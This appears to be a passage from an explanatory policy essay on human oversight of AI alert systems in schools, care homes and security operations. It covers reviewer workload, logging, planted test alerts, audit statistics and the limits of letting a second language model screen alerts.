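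One person can't do all of the oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates oversight of single outputs in real time from oversight of the system's overall performance and of its compliance with rules. It offers a template for recording who monitors, decides and intervenes at each level. Trying the template on a hiring system showed that two people shared the formal responsibility and that each might leave a problem to the other. A school that filled it in might find the same problem between its counsellor and deputy head.

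### Setting the threshold by review capacity

Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes for each alert, so she can handle at most 20 an hour. If 10 arrive in an average hour, each waits about three minutes before she opens it. If 18 arrive, the average wait is 27 minutes, because alerts bunch together and she has little spare time to catch up. (The figures come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that alerts arrive at random and that review times vary widely.)

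A deployer should work out how many alerts its reviewers can read with time to spare, and set the alert threshold to produce about that many. It can estimate how many alerts a threshold will produce by running the software alongside its existing checks for a few weeks before anyone relies on it.

If reviewers can keep up with the alerts only at a threshold that would miss too many children, the deployer needs more reviewers or should not use the software to detect that danger.

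EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift and assigning no other tasks during oversight. An employer of remote reviewers could do both, but a care home with two carers on duty at night could not. The home should therefore use only alerts that a carer can check by walking to the room.

### Showing the evidence behind an alert

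A reviewer needs the footage or the whole conversation, including what came before and after the moment that set off the alert. She also needs to know how reliable the software's score is. The screen could show, for example, that two of the last 500 alerts with similar scores were real.

Explanations from the software help reviewers less reliably. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Reviewers may stop checking a recommendation once they see a short, plausible reason for it.

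Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the system's output, when a minute's delay is safe. This is difficult with alerts, because an alert already tells the reviewer that the system flagged the clip. A deployer could mix some unflagged clips into the queue and hide the scores until the reviewer has decided. The unflagged clips would also help the deployer look for events the system missed.

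### One cancellation that binds everyone

Each shift needs one named person who can stop the response by canceling the alert. Kenwood High School had no such person. A deployer can support the person in this role by sending recipients a link to the alert's current status instead of a picture. A police dispatcher can also check that status.

For serious decisions, EDPS recommends a second reviewer. The two can work in sequence, or each can judge the alert without seeing the other's answer, so that neither simply follows the other. The deployer must also decide what happens when they disagree. In the earlier example of a school with nine true alerts and 100 false ones, suppose that the second reviewer is as good as the first and that their mistakes are independent.

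| Rule | True alerts kept | False alarms let through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 8.1 | 5 |
| Act if either reviewer confirms | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Act only if both confirm | 7.3 | 0.25 |

Acting when either reviewer confirms an alert makes sense if the response is a talk with a counsellor. Requiring both to confirm is more attractive if the response is armed police, although it nearly doubles the number of true alerts that reviewers dismiss, from 0.9 to 1.7. Real reviewers miss some of the same things, so adding a second one will help less than it does in the table.

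### Nights and outages

A deployer has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers an alert. An unanswered fall alert could go to a second carer after one minute and to the nurse in charge after two. An unanswered alert about a pupil's message could go to a trained person on call.

Outages are more dangerous because staff can mistake a broken system for a quiet night. The software can signal every few minutes that each camera is working, with an alarm at the staff desk if the signal stops. Staff then go back to checking in person, which requires enough people in the building who still know how. A home that has cut its night staff to the number needed to answer alerts has too few people to do the rounds. The EDPS recommends periodically testing how well people make decisions without the system. A ward could do this by switching the screens off for one planned night with extra staff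 on duty.

### Logging every decision

A useful log records the evidence the reviewer saw, her decision and reason, how long she took and what had actually happened. She should give a reason both when she accepts an alert and when she dismisses one. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report only when they override a system may let its mistakes stand.

An auditor can then compare the reviewers' decisions with the software's record. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. An external audit in Spain found that police followed the advice of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether they were careless, because the advice may usually have been right. But if a school reviewer confirmed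 95% of alerts from software whose alerts are wrong more than nine times in ten, she would clearly not be checking them.

The number of overrides also needs context. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides, reports of near misses and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. An auditor could take 20 cancelled alerts and find out who, if anyone, acted on them anyway.

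The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests auditing a sample of logged decisions, for example 10%, that includes different outcomes. For monitoring systems, dismissed alerts should make up the larger part of the sample, because the people they concern are unlikely to complain.

### A way to challenge the decision

When someone has acted on an alert, the child, patient or family should normally learn what the software flagged, who reviewed it and how to dispute it. Someone other than the original reviewer should consider any challenge. If it succeeds, the deployer should correct its own record and tell the police or social workers who received the alert about the correction, because correcting a school's file does not remove a pupil's name from a police database.

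A pupil should be able to explain herself before the school contacts her parents, unless the danger is immediate. Young children and patients with dementia need someone to speak for them, such as a relative, an advocate or a member of staff who wasn't involved.

The same channel should accept reports of missed events, because alert logs don't record them. For example, a daughter might discover that her father lay on the floor for an hour without triggering an alert.

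### When to switch it off

Managers find it easier to agree on limits before they have spent money and announced a success. A deployer could agree to suspend a system, or one type of alert, if any of these happens:

- a responder acts on an alert after the named person has cancelled it
- reviewers miss more than an agreed share of test alerts
- alerts regularly wait so long that help would come too late
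- a shift begins without a named reviewer
- the vendor changes the software, until reviewers have repeated the tests

EDPS also wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system without fear of punishment if they suspect a wider fault. A nurse doesn't have this authority if she first needs approval from a board that meets monthly. She also needs a safe alternative to switch to, or she will reasonably leave a bad system running.

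### Planted test alerts

Airports have tested their X-ray screeners this way for years. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the item, the system shows whether it was planted. The pictures provide a measure of her performance and give her something to find, which matters because people are worse at noticing things they rarely see.

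Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. But the screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted alerts may therefore catch fewer than 90% of real dangers.

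About 100 planted images per screener were enough to compare screeners roughly. If a score affects someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard, which took an average of 214 images. They also found that the test became less informative as scores rose, because nearly everyone was doing well, so deployers should keep replacing the easiest test alerts.

A company whose reviewers each read 400 alerts a day could make 3% of them tests and give each reviewer 100 tests in less than two weeks. A counsellor who gets four alerts a month could not reach that number in a reasonable time, so a school should test its procedure as a whole rather than rank its staff.

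Planted alerts need safeguards in a school or hospital. The system should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides, before the alert reaches a parent or the police, and should hold tests back when real alerts are waiting. Some planted alerts should show something harmless, such as a song lyric or an umbrella, because a reviewer who confirms everything would get a perfect score if every test showed a real danger. The airport study couldn't measure mistaken confirmations because its system didn't record usable data on false alarms.

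#### Testing the rest of the response

A planted alert skips the software's detection step, so it can't show which events the software misses. To test that, someone has to stage an event. For example, a member of staff can lie on the floor of an empty bedroom, as if after a fall, while a colleague times how long a carer takes to arrive.

The whole sequence matters because, as *AI in Long-Term Care* explains, an accurate fall detector helps residents only if staff act on its alerts in time. Suppose residents wear their sensors 90% of the time, the software detects 95% of falls that happen while the sensors are worn, and a carer arrives in time after 80% of alerts. If these rates are independent, only about 68% of falls lead to timely help, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate.

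A drill can also test cancellations. A district could send a clearly labelled test alert to all its usual recipients, cancel it, and two minutes later ask each of them whether the alert is still active. Such a drill might have exposed the weakness at Kenwood without involving any pupils.

### What a perfect score proves

If reviewers catch all 30 planted alerts, their true miss rate could still be about 10%. Reviewers who miss a share p of such alerts have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching n in a row. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, which is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

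If reviewers catch all 30 test alerts, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is about 10% (3 ÷ 30). If they miss even one, the limit rises to about 15%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, they would have to catch 300 in a row. Pooling results can also hide a weak reviewer. If ten people get three test alerts each, someone who misses half of all dangers still has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

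The same rule applies to items the software didn't flag. If auditors read a random 3,000 of them and find no missed events, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. Among a million unflagged items, that would be about 1,000 missed events, though there may be far fewer, or none. This holds only if the auditors recognise a danger when they read it.

Random samples are a poor way to find rare dangers. If one of 9,891 pupils with no alert is in danger, checking 3,000 of them at random gives only a 30% chance of including her, and means reading the private writing of at least 2,999 pupils who are safe. Auditors will usually learn more from items that scored just below the alert threshold and from dangers that came to light in other ways. If 12 pupils told a counsellor last year that they had written about suicide on a school account, the school can check how many of them the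 software flagged. Those 12 aren't a random sample, because they were willing to talk, but their cases can reveal dangers the software missed.

### Letting a second AI model screen the alerts

A deployer that can't afford enough reviewers may want another AI model to screen the alerts first. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, for example, proposes combining a language model with fixed rules to handle alerts in care homes. The best recent figures on how much work such screening saves and how many real alerts it misses come from cybersecurity, where staff also receive many false alarms and few real ones.

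In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also between a third and a half of the alerts about real attacks. Suppose a model closed 90% of the false alerts and 40% of the true ones in the school with nine true alerts and 100 false ones. The reviewer would have about 15 alerts to read instead of 109, but before she read any of them, the number of pupils in danger who were missed would already have risen from 1 to 4.6.

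Better design can reduce these errors. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested five common ways of using a language model to investigate security alerts, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attacks. The models often dismissed an alert because a search had found nothing. Asking a model to review its own work made the results worse. In one approach, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

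Tsegai and colleagues then had one AI agent propose a decision, another challenge it separately and a third judge between them. They required stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This version missed 3.1% of attacks and sent 18.4% of alerts to people. Making dismissal harder is worth copying, but the result may not carry over to children's messages. In the test data, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity, whereas a pupil quoting a song can use the same words as one making a threat.

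#### Shared blind spots

A second model helps most when it is right where the first is wrong, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies, so buying the second model from a different vendor may help less than a school expects.

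*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that models' errors overlapped even more when they graded written work. More expensive language models repeated one cheap model's most confident errors 96% of the time and another's 86.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been about half. Passing uncertain cases from a cheap model to an expensive one saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

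A reviewer who sees that two models agree may therefore trust the alert more than she should. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that checking models' answers for contradictions won't reveal an error they share and make consistently. An added model that reads only the alerts also won't help a girl whose slang the original software failed to flag.

The second model is safer in roles where its mistakes can waste time but can't keep an alert from the reviewer. It can put the most urgent alerts first in her queue, or recheck the ones she dismissed. In the school example, she dismisses 0.9 true alerts and 95 false ones. A model that flagged 60% of those true alerts and 10% of the false ones would give her about ten to look at again, and reduce the number of pupils missed from 1.9 to 1.4. The gain would be smaller if the model misread the same messages she did.

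### What if good oversight costs more than it saves?

Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. At $20 an hour, that is about $175,000 before training, sick pay or a second reviewer. The school district in Vancouver, Washington, paid about $109,000 a year for its monitoring software, including the vendor's own reviewers. Vendors can charge less because many districts share the same reviewers. Sharing reviewers is a sensible way to reduce the cost, provided that districts can plant test alerts and see the results.

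Oversight can also take up all the time that monitoring saves in a care home. In the earlier example of a home with microphones, the 200 room checks a night would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each. Listening to 60 alerts for a minute each and visiting 20 rooms for two minutes each would take 1 hour and 40 minutes. That saves five hours, and the home could use one of them for tests and audits. But if the microphones raise 180 alerts and 120 of them need a visit, staff spend seven hours on them, more than they spent on the old rounds.

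EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the deployer should not put it into use until the vendor has fixed it. Applied literally, that would rule out most software that looks for rare dangers, because most of its alerts will be false. The rule seems too strict for a fall alert, where a false alarm means a short walk for a carer, but it is much more reasonable for a gun detector, where a false alarm can bring armed police to a child.

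How much an organisation spends on checking an alert should depend on the response it triggers. A care home doesn't need a separate reviewer for an alert that only asks a carer to look in on someone. A school that wants software to call the police needs trained reviewers on duty whenever the software runs. If the school can't pay for them, it can run the software for fewer hours or not buy it.

Supporters of the technology could object that this standard would leave some people with no protection. A home that can't afford night rounds might be safer with a poorly supervised fall detector than with nothing, which is a fair reason to buy one, but not a reason for a home that has night rounds to stop them. If proper oversight would cost more than the staff a system replaces, the projected saving depends on skipping that oversight, and the home should compare the system with spending the same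 money on another carer.
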